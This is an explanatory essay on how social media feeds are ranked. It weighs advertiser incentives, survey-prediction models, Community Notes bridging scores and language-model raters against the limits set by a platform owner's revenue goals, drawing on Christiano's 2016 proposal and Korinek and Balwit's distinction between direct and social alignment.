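Madio and Quinn then compare the platform's choice with the one that would be best for users, advertisers and the platform together, leaving out any pleasure users take in unsafe material. The platform removes too much when users hardly care and advertisers have a lot to lose. It tends to remove too little when users like the material and advertisers don't mind it much. It can also remove too little even when users strongly dislike the material, because a cleaner platform attracts more advertisers, whose ads annoy users.

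Advertising may also give a platform little reason to improve its moderation. In a model by Liu (2021), a platform that charges subscriptions always gains from better moderation technology, while one funded by advertising may not.

Advertisers mostly choose what to avoid by subject, not by whether a post is true. According to *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), the categories they avoid range from violent or adult material to controversial political discourse. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) finds that commercial brand-safety tools are inconsistent with one another in how they rate articles from reputable news outlets for violence, crime, sexual content and so on. A check based on subject can reject an accurate report of a murder trial and pass a false claim about vitamins. Both the explainer on a disputed bill and the jab might lose their advertisements.

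A platform can also meet much of the demand by moving the advertisement and leaving the post up, as X's default ad placement program does. That doesn't help when the damage comes from the platform's general reputation, which is the case Madio and Quinn describe. GroupM's warning, for example, covered all of Twitter. But a company can repair its reputation with advertisers without making its discussions more accurate or better reasoned.

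### Christiano's reasons for optimism

The people in a company may also want things other than revenue. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, relied partly on this in *Optimizing the news feed* (2016), which proposed training feeds on users' considered judgement. He expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually in that direction over the next decade, and thought it would probably be a bad sign if they didn't. When he shared the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader asked why a company that maximises profit would do this.

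Christiano replied that the change would cost little revenue, and that the owners and engineers of these companies don't care only about profit. If both are true, even a mild preference for doing right by users could be enough for a company to make the change. He also expected pressure from public opinion. If Google, for example, ran its services this way and people understood the benefits, Facebook would look bad to customers, and above all to the people it hoped to hire, for continuing to optimise for things its users didn't want.

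He put the chance at over 50% that within five years Google or Facebook would have a service that surveyed users in detail about what they wanted to see and explicitly optimised for the answers. On a generous reading he was right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on how YouTube predicts survey answers and uses the predictions in its ranking. But YouTube uses them alongside predictions of engagement, so its ranking falls well short of a feed built around what people say they want.

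The sceptical reader doubted that concern for its image would push Facebook very far, because the company must have seen the complaints coming for years and its past behaviour was the best guide to what it would do next. The reader cited fake message notifications designed to get people to install Facebook's messaging app. Christiano agreed that Facebook had probably got worse as it turned to making money. But he thought that technology companies' organisation and culture had gradually changed, especially around machine learning, and that more responsible optimisation was probably much more feasible than it had been five years earlier. He added that public appetite for it was growing rapidly, so the lack of action up to then didn't prove much.

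A former Facebook employee in the same discussion said that Facebook received so much poor criticism, for instance for merely running experiments, that it had learned to ignore good criticism too. If so, public image is an unreliable source of pressure, because a company responds to whatever causes an outcry, and a gradual decline in the quality of discussion seldom causes one. Hiring seems to be a stronger source of pressure, since engineers know more than the public about what a ranking system optimises for. But it works only while the company needs people who could easily work elsewhere and who care enough to do so.

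All of this depends on the change costing little, because owners who would give up 1% of revenue for a better feed might not give up 10%.

### Whether the market would get there anyway

Christiano also made a much stronger claim in the comments. He thought that in equilibrium, meaning once companies and users have fully adjusted to one another, services like Facebook would maximise total welfare and then take their share efficiently, for example as a payment. He thought the only question was how long this would take.

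The two feeds from Kleinberg and colleagues' model can illustrate the reasoning. A user sees six posts a session on the moreish feed and gets no net benefit, but sees two posts on the other feed and gets a benefit of 4. Suppose each post earns the company *b* in advertising, in the same units. The moreish feed brings in 6*b*. The better feed brings in only 2*b* from advertising, but the user would also pay a fee of up to 4 for it. With the full fee, the company earns more from the better feed whenever *b* is less than 1, which is also exactly when that feed creates more value for the user and the company together. On this argument, a company that leaves users with a bad feed earns less than it could.

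The sceptical reader replied that in many economic models the equilibrium does not maximise welfare, and that it does so only under quite specific conditions. The reader asked whether Christiano thought that markets were generally efficient or that Facebook was special.

The simplest of these models is a monopoly that has to charge everyone the same price. Add a second user, who gains only 1 from the better feed, and ignore advertising. The company earns 4 by charging 4, which only the first user will pay, and 2 by charging 1, which both will pay. It therefore charges 4 and excludes the second user, although serving them would cost nothing. Christiano's result requires the company to charge each person roughly what the feed is worth to them, which it can't do without knowing that amount.

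*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that competition, the usual remedy for monopoly, works as well for recommendation platforms as for firms selling identical products. Perfect competition makes such firms serve their customers fully. But recommendation systems learn from their users, so what one person gets from a platform also depends on which platform everyone else has chosen. A rival that tries to serve its users well may still give worse recommendations if it has few of them. In Madio and Quinn's model, two platforms that compete harder for users also moderate less, because neither wants to lose people who enjoy unsafe material.

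The argument also depends on the user being the buyer. In an ordinary sale, buyer and seller both want a deal, even if they disagree about the price. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a comment on the political scientist Henry Farrell's reply to the economist Alex Tabarrok, points out that even this shared interest is in doubt when the product is a user's attention and the buyer is an advertiser. Some advertisers want to inform the user, but others would profit from worsening the user's judgement.

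Even a company that charged each user exactly what the feed was worth to them would consider only the interests of its users, its advertisers and itself. Partisans might pay for a feed full of rumours about people who never use the platform, and advertisers would object only if the rumours embarrassed them.

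## The view that a model of users' considered judgement can repair ranking

A company that wants to rank posts by users' considered judgement first has to find out what that judgement is. The well-meaning company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model goes wrong because it can see only how long people stay. Technical optimists believe a platform can ask a small share of its users for their considered judgement and use machine learning to predict everyone else's from the answers.

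### What to optimise and how

In his essay of 1 December 2016, Christiano separates the problem of deciding what a good feed is from the problem of finding an algorithm that produces one. He suggests using machine learning for the second. Arguments about clickbait and fake news often mix the two problems. For example, a rule that demotes headlines ending in a question mark combines an opinion about what is bad with a guess about how to spot it. If a company instead collects examples of what users endorse on reflection, a model can find the patterns, including some that no rule-writer would have thought of.

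Facebook already surveyed some users and made ad hoc corrections, such as demoting posts that beg for likes. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano described his proposal as in some sense a formalisation of this practice. The sceptical reader later took the plan to differ from what Facebook did in up to three ways: Facebook would optimise only for what users want, not engagement or revenue; it would go by what they want on reflection; and it would predict each person's wishes separately.

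In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argue that a feed should serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They reason that if such a feed were valuable and easy to build, some company would presumably have built it already. They conclude that it is valuable but hard to build, and that much of the research is a public good, which companies tend to underfund. They expect heavy investment once someone shows that it works, and guess that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that moment three years closer. They put the chance that this picture is badly wrong at about 30%.

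On this view, the main obstacle is technical, so better techniques should lead to progress. The three most developed techniques are models that predict survey answers, scoring by agreement across political lines, and language models that rate posts.

### Predicting what people would say if asked

Users' reactions to a post often differ from their judgement of it. Meta has seen people like a post and then tell the company they want to see fewer such posts. A survey model is meant to predict the judgement.

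Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a model for short videos. Every day, Meta asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions one question about a video they have just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, which the engineers reduce to yes or no. They then train a small model to predict the answer. Its inputs include predictions, such as likes and watch time, that the main ranking model already makes for every user and video, so it can estimate answers for people who never saw the survey. The estimated probability is then added to the value function as another term.

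Meta compared the model with its earlier rule of thumb for spotting people's interests. When the new model identified a video as a match, users agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with the old rule. The new model also found 66.1% of the videos that users called a match, up from 45.4%.

The team behind the "likely to return" survey published the rule it uses to turn a prediction into a change of rank. Bakhshi and colleagues write *p* for the predicted chance that the user would say yes:

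- If *p* is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount *α*.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by *β* × (0.38 − *p*), so the least promising videos lose most.
- If *p* lies in between, the score stays the same.

The team set the upper cut-off so that users would actually return for 80% of the videos above it, and the lower one so that they would not return for 60% of the videos below it. The survey model therefore has no effect on videos that score between the cut-offs, where its predictions are less certain.

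In January 2017, YouTube started using a measure of satisfaction drawn from a continuous survey, according to Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017). The company was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said he had the idea after watching a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought it was really good, and realised that YouTube's data held almost nothing about how much he had liked it.

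By 2021 YouTube had a metric called "valued watchtime", which it describes in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Users rate a video from one to five stars and explain high and low ratings. Time spent on a video counts only if the user gives it four or five stars. Suppose a user would watch a rambling video for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of rating it that highly, and a good tutorial for 8 minutes, with a 90% chance. Ranking by expected valued watchtime puts the tutorial first, with 7.2 minutes to the rambling video's 6, even though the user would watch the rambling video for longer. YouTube trains a model to predict everyone's ratings and keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

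Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using item-level surveys. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it could achieve higher correlations in certain cases.

If the model's predictions and users' actual opinions both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 between them means the model will correctly predict which of two posts a user prefers about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. But a ranking system picks a few dozen posts out of thousands. The 1% of posts with the highest predictions would be, on average, about half a standard deviation better than the whole pool in users' actual opinion, a fifth of the improvement a perfect predictor would achieve. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because platforms usually survey people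 about posts that the ranking has already selected, and the correlation could be different in the full pool.

### The question decides what the model learns

Small changes in the wording of survey questions produce different answers, and so different feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. Asking whether they like a post can also give different results from asking whether it is "good for the world". On most five-point scales, people choose 4 or 5, which gives the company little information, so YouTube once offered "not good" followed by four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

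Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether answers to three survey questions helped predict who would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the "likely to return" question raised that to 83%, while answers about the user's interests made almost no difference and "worth your time" answers made none. A company that chose its question by how well the answers predict return visits would therefore drop "worth your time", even though it is the closest of the three to considered judgement.

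A company can also choose its survey question to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way might well improve the feed, but the ranking then depends in large part on the staff's judgement, which the users' answers serve to legitimise.

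### Approval from people who disagree

A survey model gives each user what that user approves of, so a partisan who approves of the hostile remark in the earlier example will keep seeing such remarks. Bridging avoids this by favouring items approved by people who usually disagree. The best-documented example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme. Contributors write short notes adding context to posts that may mislead, and other contributors rate the notes.

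*Community Notes by X* explains that "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Each contributor rates only a small fraction of the notes, so a table with a row for every contributor and a column for every note would be nearly empty. The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a method that describes each row and column of such a table with a few numbers. *Understanding Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, gives the equation:

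*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- *r*ᵤₙ is the rating the model predicts that user *u* will give note *n*.
- *μ* is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this user is.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

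The algorithm adjusts all the numbers until the predicted ratings fit the real ones. The resulting scale is largely ideological, although the algorithm isn't given users' political leanings. The fitting procedure penalises large values of *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ more heavily than large values of *f*, so it explains as much as it can by viewpoint. A note therefore gets a high *i*ₙ only for support that viewpoint can't explain. X uses *i*ₙ as the note's score, with a threshold of about 0.4 for showing the note to the public.

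Suppose eight left-wing users (*f*ᵤ = −1) and two right-wing users (*f*ᵤ = +1) rate two notes. All ten are equally lenient, so *i*ᵤ is zero, and *μ* is 0.3. The example leaves out the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all ten | Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | Score (*i*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that scores a point for the left | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
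| Note that both sides find helpful | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

The partisan note has the higher average rating because most of the raters are left-wing, but the equation attributes their support to viewpoint. A left-wing user's predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and a right-wing user's is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The partisan note scores 0.20, and would still score 0.20 if another hundred left-wing users supported it, so it stays hidden while the other note appears.

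But if one of the two right-wing raters switched to "helpful", the score would jump to 0.45 and the note would appear. Real notes usually have more raters, but the example shows why people who can pass as members of the other side have so much power. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, after allowing for ideology, the model gives all raters equal influence, however good their judgement. They propose a version that accounts for rater quality, so that the system needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate.

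The same arithmetic could rank posts, with likes or survey answers in place of the ratings. An internal Facebook study from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gives platforms some reason to expect this to work. It found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side. Like a quality score, a bridging score is the same for every viewer, so it also addresses some of the harm to third parties.

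But agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy. People on both sides may like a false story about a heroic dog, and a party's supporters may never accept an accurate note that embarrasses it. The basic model also has only one scale of viewpoints, so it could wrongly classify a note as common ground when the real disagreement is on a different one, such as between landlords and tenants.

### Language models as raters

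Surveys and bridging both need people to react to a post before the system can learn much about it. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can rate a post as soon as it is published. The model scores the text on each of the operator's written criteria, such as whether the post insults anyone, whether it gives reasons for its claims and whether those claims are true. Participants at the 2024 workshop expected such models to label quality faster and more cheaply than people, though Cunningham and colleagues call that discussion speculative.

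Researchers have since built working versions. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, have a language model label which basic human values each post expresses. A post's position then depends on a weighted sum:

score = (weight for value 1 × how far the post expresses it) + (weight for value 2 × how far the post expresses it) + …

Users can set the weights themselves or let the system learn them, and a negative weight moves posts expressing that value down the feed. The labels don't depend on who is reading, so a platform could label each post once and reuse the labels for millions of people.

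*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to interview a user about their ideal feed and then rate posts to build it. The rating takes several minutes, which is much too slow for a live feed. Most of that time is spent finding the relevant posts, which a faster search method could do instead. A smaller model trained on the user's preferences might do the rating. The large model would still conduct the interview, where participants found its suggestions of topics, framings and emotions useful.

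Interviews can also cover things that a question about a single video can't. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the posts that draw engagement from the posts an ideal feed would put first. They judged feeds as a whole, by their balance and range of perspectives, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. A feed can be lopsided even when each post in it is worth reading. The design proposed in *Compass* (2026) keeps adjusting the feed to reflections that users offer while using it, rather than relying on a one-off setting.

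How far to trust the ratings depends on the criterion. Much of what makes a post civil or well reasoned is in its text, but checking its accuracy often requires outside information, which a language model may not have if the post is about an event from that morning. Civility can also be hard to judge, because the same words can be an insult in one forum and a running joke in another. *VASTU* (2026) finds that language models struggle to recognise the values of online communities.

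The people who write the criteria may not agree either. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, reports on panels of journalists and technologists who tried to define goals for selecting news. The panels found "credibility" and "diversity" very hard to turn into instructions for an algorithm, and one journalist said that the platforms had inherited the profession's own confusion. Someone still has to choose a definition before a language model can apply it millions of times a day.

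### Few answers, from unusual people

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, warn that in ordinary training the far more numerous clicks and watch times would outweigh these answers. They therefore give the answers their own small set of adjustable numbers inside the model, largely separate from those trained on behavioural data. They then train the main model to match this separate part's predictions of which of two videos a user would prefer. Kuaishou now uses the method in its live system.

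Li and colleagues check that the survey answers mean something by showing that satisfied users also engage with the video more than they usually do. This suggests that users aren't clicking answers at random, but it is less useful for showing that the survey serves its main purpose, which is to catch cases where engagement and satisfaction differ.

People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Suppose heavy users make up half of all viewers but give 80% of the answers, and 70% of them like a certain kind of video, compared with 40% of light users. The raw survey shows 64% approval, although the true figure is 55%. Both Meta teams correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. The correction works only for differences the company can measure. If the most irritated light users ignore surveys, the weighting will count the answers of contented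 light users in their place.

The timing of a survey can also bias its results. Kuaishou surveys users only after they have watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, which leaves out anyone who swiped away immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues' survey could follow any video, including skipped ones.

### Gaming the survey and its substitutes

Surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons that are always available, because the platform picks respondents at random. A creator can ask fans for likes but can't choose who gets a survey. Cunningham and colleagues note that some users report or block posts strategically, to push them down in other people's feeds.

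The models that stand in for surveys are easier to fool. Meta's model for Reels relies on predictions of engagement, so a trick that raises predicted likes may also raise the predicted survey answer, at least until enough disappointed users have filled in real surveys. The survey answers that YouTube holds back from training would help its engineers notice such a trick, because predicted and actual ratings would diverge. Writers can fool a language model that rates civility by learning to phrase contempt politely.

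### Whose judgement counts

People can be sincerely satisfied with falsehoods. YouTube's executives acknowledged in 2017 that if a user called a video about a faked moon landing one of the week's best, the system would recommend it more widely. "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth," said Guillaume Chaslot, a former member of its recommendations team, in a story Arab News carried.

YouTube later chose to overrule its users on such subjects. Human evaluators follow public guidelines and consider, for example, what expertise a video needs and whether it is misleading or could cause harm. Doctors help evaluate health claims. YouTube trains models to reproduce these verdicts for every video on the site and demotes any classed as "borderline", even if its fans would rate it highly. Users' own ratings can still guide recommendations of music and comedy.

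The methods rank the hostile remark about a politician differently. A survey model keeps it in the feeds of people who approve of it, and bridging lowers it for everyone. A language model told to value civility also lowers it, but one told to value accuracy might leave its rank unchanged. Better predictions won't settle which ranking is right. Vendrov and Nixon add that a system built to spare people unpleasant emotions could also bury justified anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

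### Judgements that the feed has shaped

People can rate only what they have seen. *PIE* (2023), which describes the system behind Facebook Watch, warns of a feedback loop in which most training data come from items the system has already recommended. If the system never shows someone local history, it gets no evidence that they would like the subject. The usual remedy is exploration, or showing some items outside a user's known interests. This often makes the feed less relevant for a while, and *PIE* is largely about keeping that loss small.

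Exploration supplies missing data but doesn't undo changes in taste. Someone who has spent two years watching furious political videos may honestly give the next one five stars. Vendrov and Nixon would ask what that person would want with more information and time, which a one-tap survey doesn't provide. Li and colleagues designed their survey to capture the immediate experience of a video and distinguish it from questionnaires about people's values. YouTube's question about the past week gives people a little more distance, and an interview gives them more still. But participants in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* frequently repeated GPT-5's suggestions and sometimes pasted them in word for word, so the interviewer also shapes the judgement it records.

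For reasons like these, few practitioners would rank a whole feed using only a survey model. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* warns that optimising for survey responses alone "is likely to fail in predictable ways" and recommends combining them with other research on users. Supporters of survey models can accept this, since even a flawed measure of users' judgement may guide ranking better than a precise measure of their clicks.

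### Scoring the 2016 forecast

Christiano thought it more than 50% likely that, by about the end of 2021, Google or Facebook would survey users in detail and explicitly optimise for what those users wanted to see.

The part about surveys came true. YouTube's system went live within weeks of his essay, and by 2021 it was collecting star ratings with reasons and predicting them for all its users. By then Facebook was predicting whether people would find a post "worth your time". Most of these questions concern single items rather than what people want from a feed as a whole, but YouTube's can fairly be called "detailed".

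The other half depends on what "explicitly optimises" means. In engineering, a system optimises for anything that has its own term in the formula it maximises. From 2017, YouTube's formula had a term for predicted survey answers. Christiano didn't say it had to be the only term, so on that reading the forecast was correct.

The proposed feed, which would optimise for users' preferences and ignore engagement, did not appear. YouTube said in 2019 that it had updated its system to focus on "viewer satisfaction instead of views", but it measured satisfaction using likes and dislikes as well as surveys. Reuters reported that its chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, interprets the evidence as showing that YouTube continued to put engagement ahead of people's well-being. Later statements do not settle the question. *Learned Ranking Function*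 (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that "directly optimizes for long-term user satisfaction", though its inputs are predictions of short-term behaviour. In 2025 a YouTube representative quoted by Search Engine Journal still listed survey responses alongside likes and dislikes.

Which of the two readings is right depends on how the company sets the weight on the survey term. If engineers raise it until users are as satisfied as they can be, the feed serves users' judgement. If they raise it only as far as it increases viewing time or return visits, the survey is another way of predicting engagement or retention. Meta reports that its top-level retention metric improved with every use of the Reels survey model it describes. It mentions no case in which it accepted lower retention because users preferred the result.

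## The view that the owner's goal limits any ranking model

A company that can predict its users' considered judgement still has to decide how much weight to give that prediction. The sceptical LessWrong reader who questioned Christiano thought his plan would fail at this point. The reader argued that Facebook cared mostly about engagement and advertising revenue, so it would serve users' preferences only as far as this didn't significantly affect its profits. The reader expected Facebook to keep manual control so it could override those preferences when necessary, or never to aim purely at them, or both.

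The reader was less dismissive of the rest of the plan. Facebook might do more to find out what people want on reflection, though it presumably had reasons for not already doing so. Predicting each person's wishes separately could bring more accusations that Facebook trapped people among views they already held. But the objection about revenue applies to any technique, including those invented after 2016.

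As evidence, the reader quoted a Slate article that Christiano had linked to. Facebook tested every change to the feed against engagement, time spent, advertising revenue and page-loading time, and an automatic alarm alerted key team members if any of these moved abnormally. The reader thought Facebook had already tried something like Christiano's plan and backed off. The article gives a milder reason for the tests, that the company had learned not to trust any single source of data.

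### A limit on lost engagement

The reader's argument can be written as a constrained optimisation problem. The company chooses the weight *w* on the quality score to

make quality as high as possible, subject to: lost engagement ≤ the company's limit

In the earlier example, the explainer overtakes the hostile jab at a weight of about 0.57. Suppose that a weight of *w* reduces the company's sessions by 0.5*w*² percent. The square is a reasonable guess because a small weight swaps only posts that were nearly tied on engagement, so each swap loses little engagement. Doubling the weight swaps about twice as many pairs, and each swap loses about twice as much on average.

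If the launch test allows a loss of 0.1% of sessions, *w* can't exceed about 0.45.

| Loss allowed (% of sessions) | Largest weight | Jab's score | Explainer's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.21 | Jab |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.46 | Jab |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.57 | Jab |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Explainer |

The order reverses at a limit of just over 0.16%. The example assumes the quality scores are correct, so a more accurate quality model wouldn't move the explainer up. If revenue were exactly proportional to sessions, the two limits would be worth about $63 million and $101 million a quarter to a company with Meta's advertising revenue. The owner would have to give up another $38 million a quarter to put the explainer first.

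Giving quality a weight of 0.1 reduces sessions by only 0.005%, so a company can truthfully say that it ranks partly for quality even though the order of these two posts stays the same. A determined team could also get round a limit on the loss from each launch by raising the weight to 0.45 in one launch and to 0.63 in the next, losing 0.1% each time. A holdout would show the combined loss, and leaders could then decide whether to accept it.

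Facebook has tuned parts of its ranking in a similar way. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes how its researchers adjusted six settings of the system that selects items for a ranking model. Their software maximised one metric while keeping another above a minimum, though improving one tended strongly to worsen the other. After 31 trial configurations, the software proposed three more close to that minimum, and one of them beat all the earlier ones. The researchers don't name the two metrics, but they mention measures of quality as an example of a constraint.

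This reverses the problem above, and the company's goal now determines whether a better model improves the feed or only recovers lost sessions. Suppose a better model halves the loss of sessions caused by weighting quality, to 0.25*w². A company that maximises quality within a 0.1% limit can raise the weight to 0.63, which puts the explainer first. A company that maximises engagement above a quality floor already meets that floor at a weight of 0.45, so it leaves the weight alone. Its loss falls from 0.1% to 0.05% of sessions, and the jab stays on top.

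Software can also do more of the search for good settings. In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019), Facebook's researchers combined a few experiments on live traffic with a crude simulator and accurately predicted how new settings would perform. This spares engineers some guesswork, but people still choose which metric to maximise and where to set the floor.

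### Where the owner keeps control

The owner's influence begins with choosing what the model is trained to predict. Facebook said in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) that it surveyed tens of thousands of people a day and had a panel of over a thousand more. It asked people to give each story one to five stars for "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" A partisan can give a high rating to a political jab under that wording, whereas asking whether a post helped people understand a bill would probably have favoured an explainer.

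The owner then sets the weight and the launch test, which includes a standard of proof as well as a limit on losses. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization* notes that in live tests of such systems the measurement error is about as large as the effects themselves. Suppose a test has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points and the company launches anything with a measured loss below 0.1%. A change with a true loss of 0.16% would pass about 27% of the time by luck. But if the team must show with 95% confidence that the loss is below 0.1%, a change that causes no loss would pass only about 26% of the time. A company can therefore block most quality changes without rejecting quality as a goal, by putting the burden of proof on the team that proposes them.

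Exceptions can undo much of the effect of a change that passes the test. If a company exempts the most-followed 1% of accounts from a quality penalty, the exemption covers far more than 1% of what people read. Some exceptions serve the public, as when YouTube overrules satisfied viewers because its evaluators find a video misleading. The sceptics argue only that the company decides which exceptions to make.

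Last, the owner can switch the model off. A team may spend two years building a good predictor of considered judgement, only for the company to drop it after a bad quarter or a change of chief executive. Publishing the code lets outsiders notice when the owner sets the model's weight to zero, but doesn't prevent the owner from doing so.

### Whose goal the model serves

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want, often don't specify which people they mean. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

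They illustrate the difference with a developer called Mark, who builds a model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model increases political polarisation. They tell two versions of the story, with the same model in both. In the first, Mark is dismayed, because he had set too narrow a goal and didn't foresee the side effect. Direct alignment has failed, and he would welcome a better model. In the second, he finds out and changes nothing. The model is doing what he wants, so direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed.

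Technical optimists mostly have the dismayed Mark in mind, and better training helps him. Sceptics have the other Mark in mind, and Korinek and Balwit think his case generally calls for pressure from outside, through social norms, laws, markets or the design of the technology.

In their terms, a feed's operator is the company, and its users are among the people affected. Even a perfect model of users' judgement could therefore lose sessions the company wanted and harm third parties.

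Society's goals are also harder to state than the sceptics sometimes imply. Korinek and Balwit point out that no general method exists, short of letting one person dictate, for combining many people's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking. They propose holding systems only to choices that nearly everyone agrees on. Most people might agree that a fake cancer cure shouldn't top the feed, but they would disagree about many political insults. An owner who decided the disputed cases purely for the public good could still get society's wishes wrong, and Korinek and Balwit say that such an owner would become a dictator.

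### Effort follows what the company measures

Discussion quality can suffer even when the platform's owner wants it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better to pay a flat salary instead.

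A ranking team with a target for sessions is in the same position as the teachers. *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* (2022), an essay by a former employee of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, recalls that staff spent a lot of time measuring active users but had no dashboards for broader product goals. Watch time, engagement and replies kept going up. Meanwhile, people who searched Facebook for restaurants in Houston got Hooters as the top result, and toxic posts rose to the top of Twitter's feed. The essay also appeared on a vendor's blog, which is a reason for some caution about the writer's enthusiasm for new metrics, but the account of the missing dashboards fits the theory.

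One remedy is to measure quality and reward it alongside sessions. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the reward for a task should be weaker when the measure is noisier, because a strong reward would mostly pay people for luck. Survey predictions are a weak measure of quality, so they would justify only a modest bonus. The reward for sessions should then be modest too, or it will pull effort away from quality. Keeping that reward modest is hard for a company whose investors look at its user numbers every quarter.

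### Replies to the sceptics

The owner's goal may not be what limits ranking models in practice. Cunningham and colleagues believe that signals other than engagement have a lot of unrealised potential and could improve outcomes for both platforms and society. They name technical obstacles that many platforms share, such as too little data, poor data and complicated trade-offs. Staff of large platforms have some reason to blame the data before they blame their employers, but they also know the data best.

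Facebook's trouble with clickbait supports them to some extent. According to an NZ Herald article, thousands of people hated many of the stories that thousands of others liked. Facebook had no "dislike" button, so its system couldn't detect this, and the company eventually acknowledged a problem with "quality content". In this case Facebook lacked information that it had a commercial reason to want.

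The same arithmetic shows the limits of this reply. Suppose better posts bring people back, so that a weight of *w* recovers 0.3*w* percent of sessions and the net loss is 0.5*w*² − 0.3*w*. A company that wants quality can then put the explainer first with a weight of 0.57 without losing sessions, and the 0.1% limit allows weights up to 0.84. But sessions peak at a weight of 0.3, where the jab still leads by 0.61 to 0.45, so a company that wants only sessions will stop there. Even though the limit allows the explainer to rank first, it will do so only if the owner wants more quality than is best for engagement.

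Another reply is that measurement can change what managers want. Partnership on AI describes research suggesting that when active use of social networks goes with well-being, it is because that use makes people feel connected. Soon afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Changes to the ranking followed. If research prompted the new goal, an owner's goal isn't fixed.

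Sceptics can also cite this episode. Zuckerberg changed the goal, so the owner still controlled it. The change was made largely by giving more weight to comments and reshares, which favours cutting remarks. In the value function, a finding about well-being became another measure of engagement.

Partnership on AI also reports that YouTube began to use "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" metrics around 2015 and that Facebook added "well-being" metrics to its feed in 2017. It notes that companies mostly adopt such metrics quietly. Outsiders could use these figures to hold a company to account, but only if the company publishes them.

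Staff also have some influence, because they word the surveys, write the criteria for quality and interpret tests in which a real loss is hard to tell from noise. On LessWrong, another reader suggested that more people who care about such things should work at Facebook, especially if they could learn how to gain power over its algorithms, but admitted that this might be hopelessly naive. The former employee in the same discussion remembered a culture in which people were excited by a billion users but didn't necessarily care about the responsibility. Korinek and Balwit also observe that a company's workers, like its shareholders and suppliers, have a clear interest in its success. Employees can probably adjust a ranking weight within the limit set by the owner's goal, but changing that limit usually requires the agreement of someone who answers for revenue.

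### Evidence that would separate the two sides

We can infer an owner's goal from how it handles changes that clearly improve quality but clearly reduce sessions or revenue. Changes that raise both quality and retention, like Meta's survey model for Reels, are almost no evidence of that goal, because an owner who cared only about return visits would launch them too.

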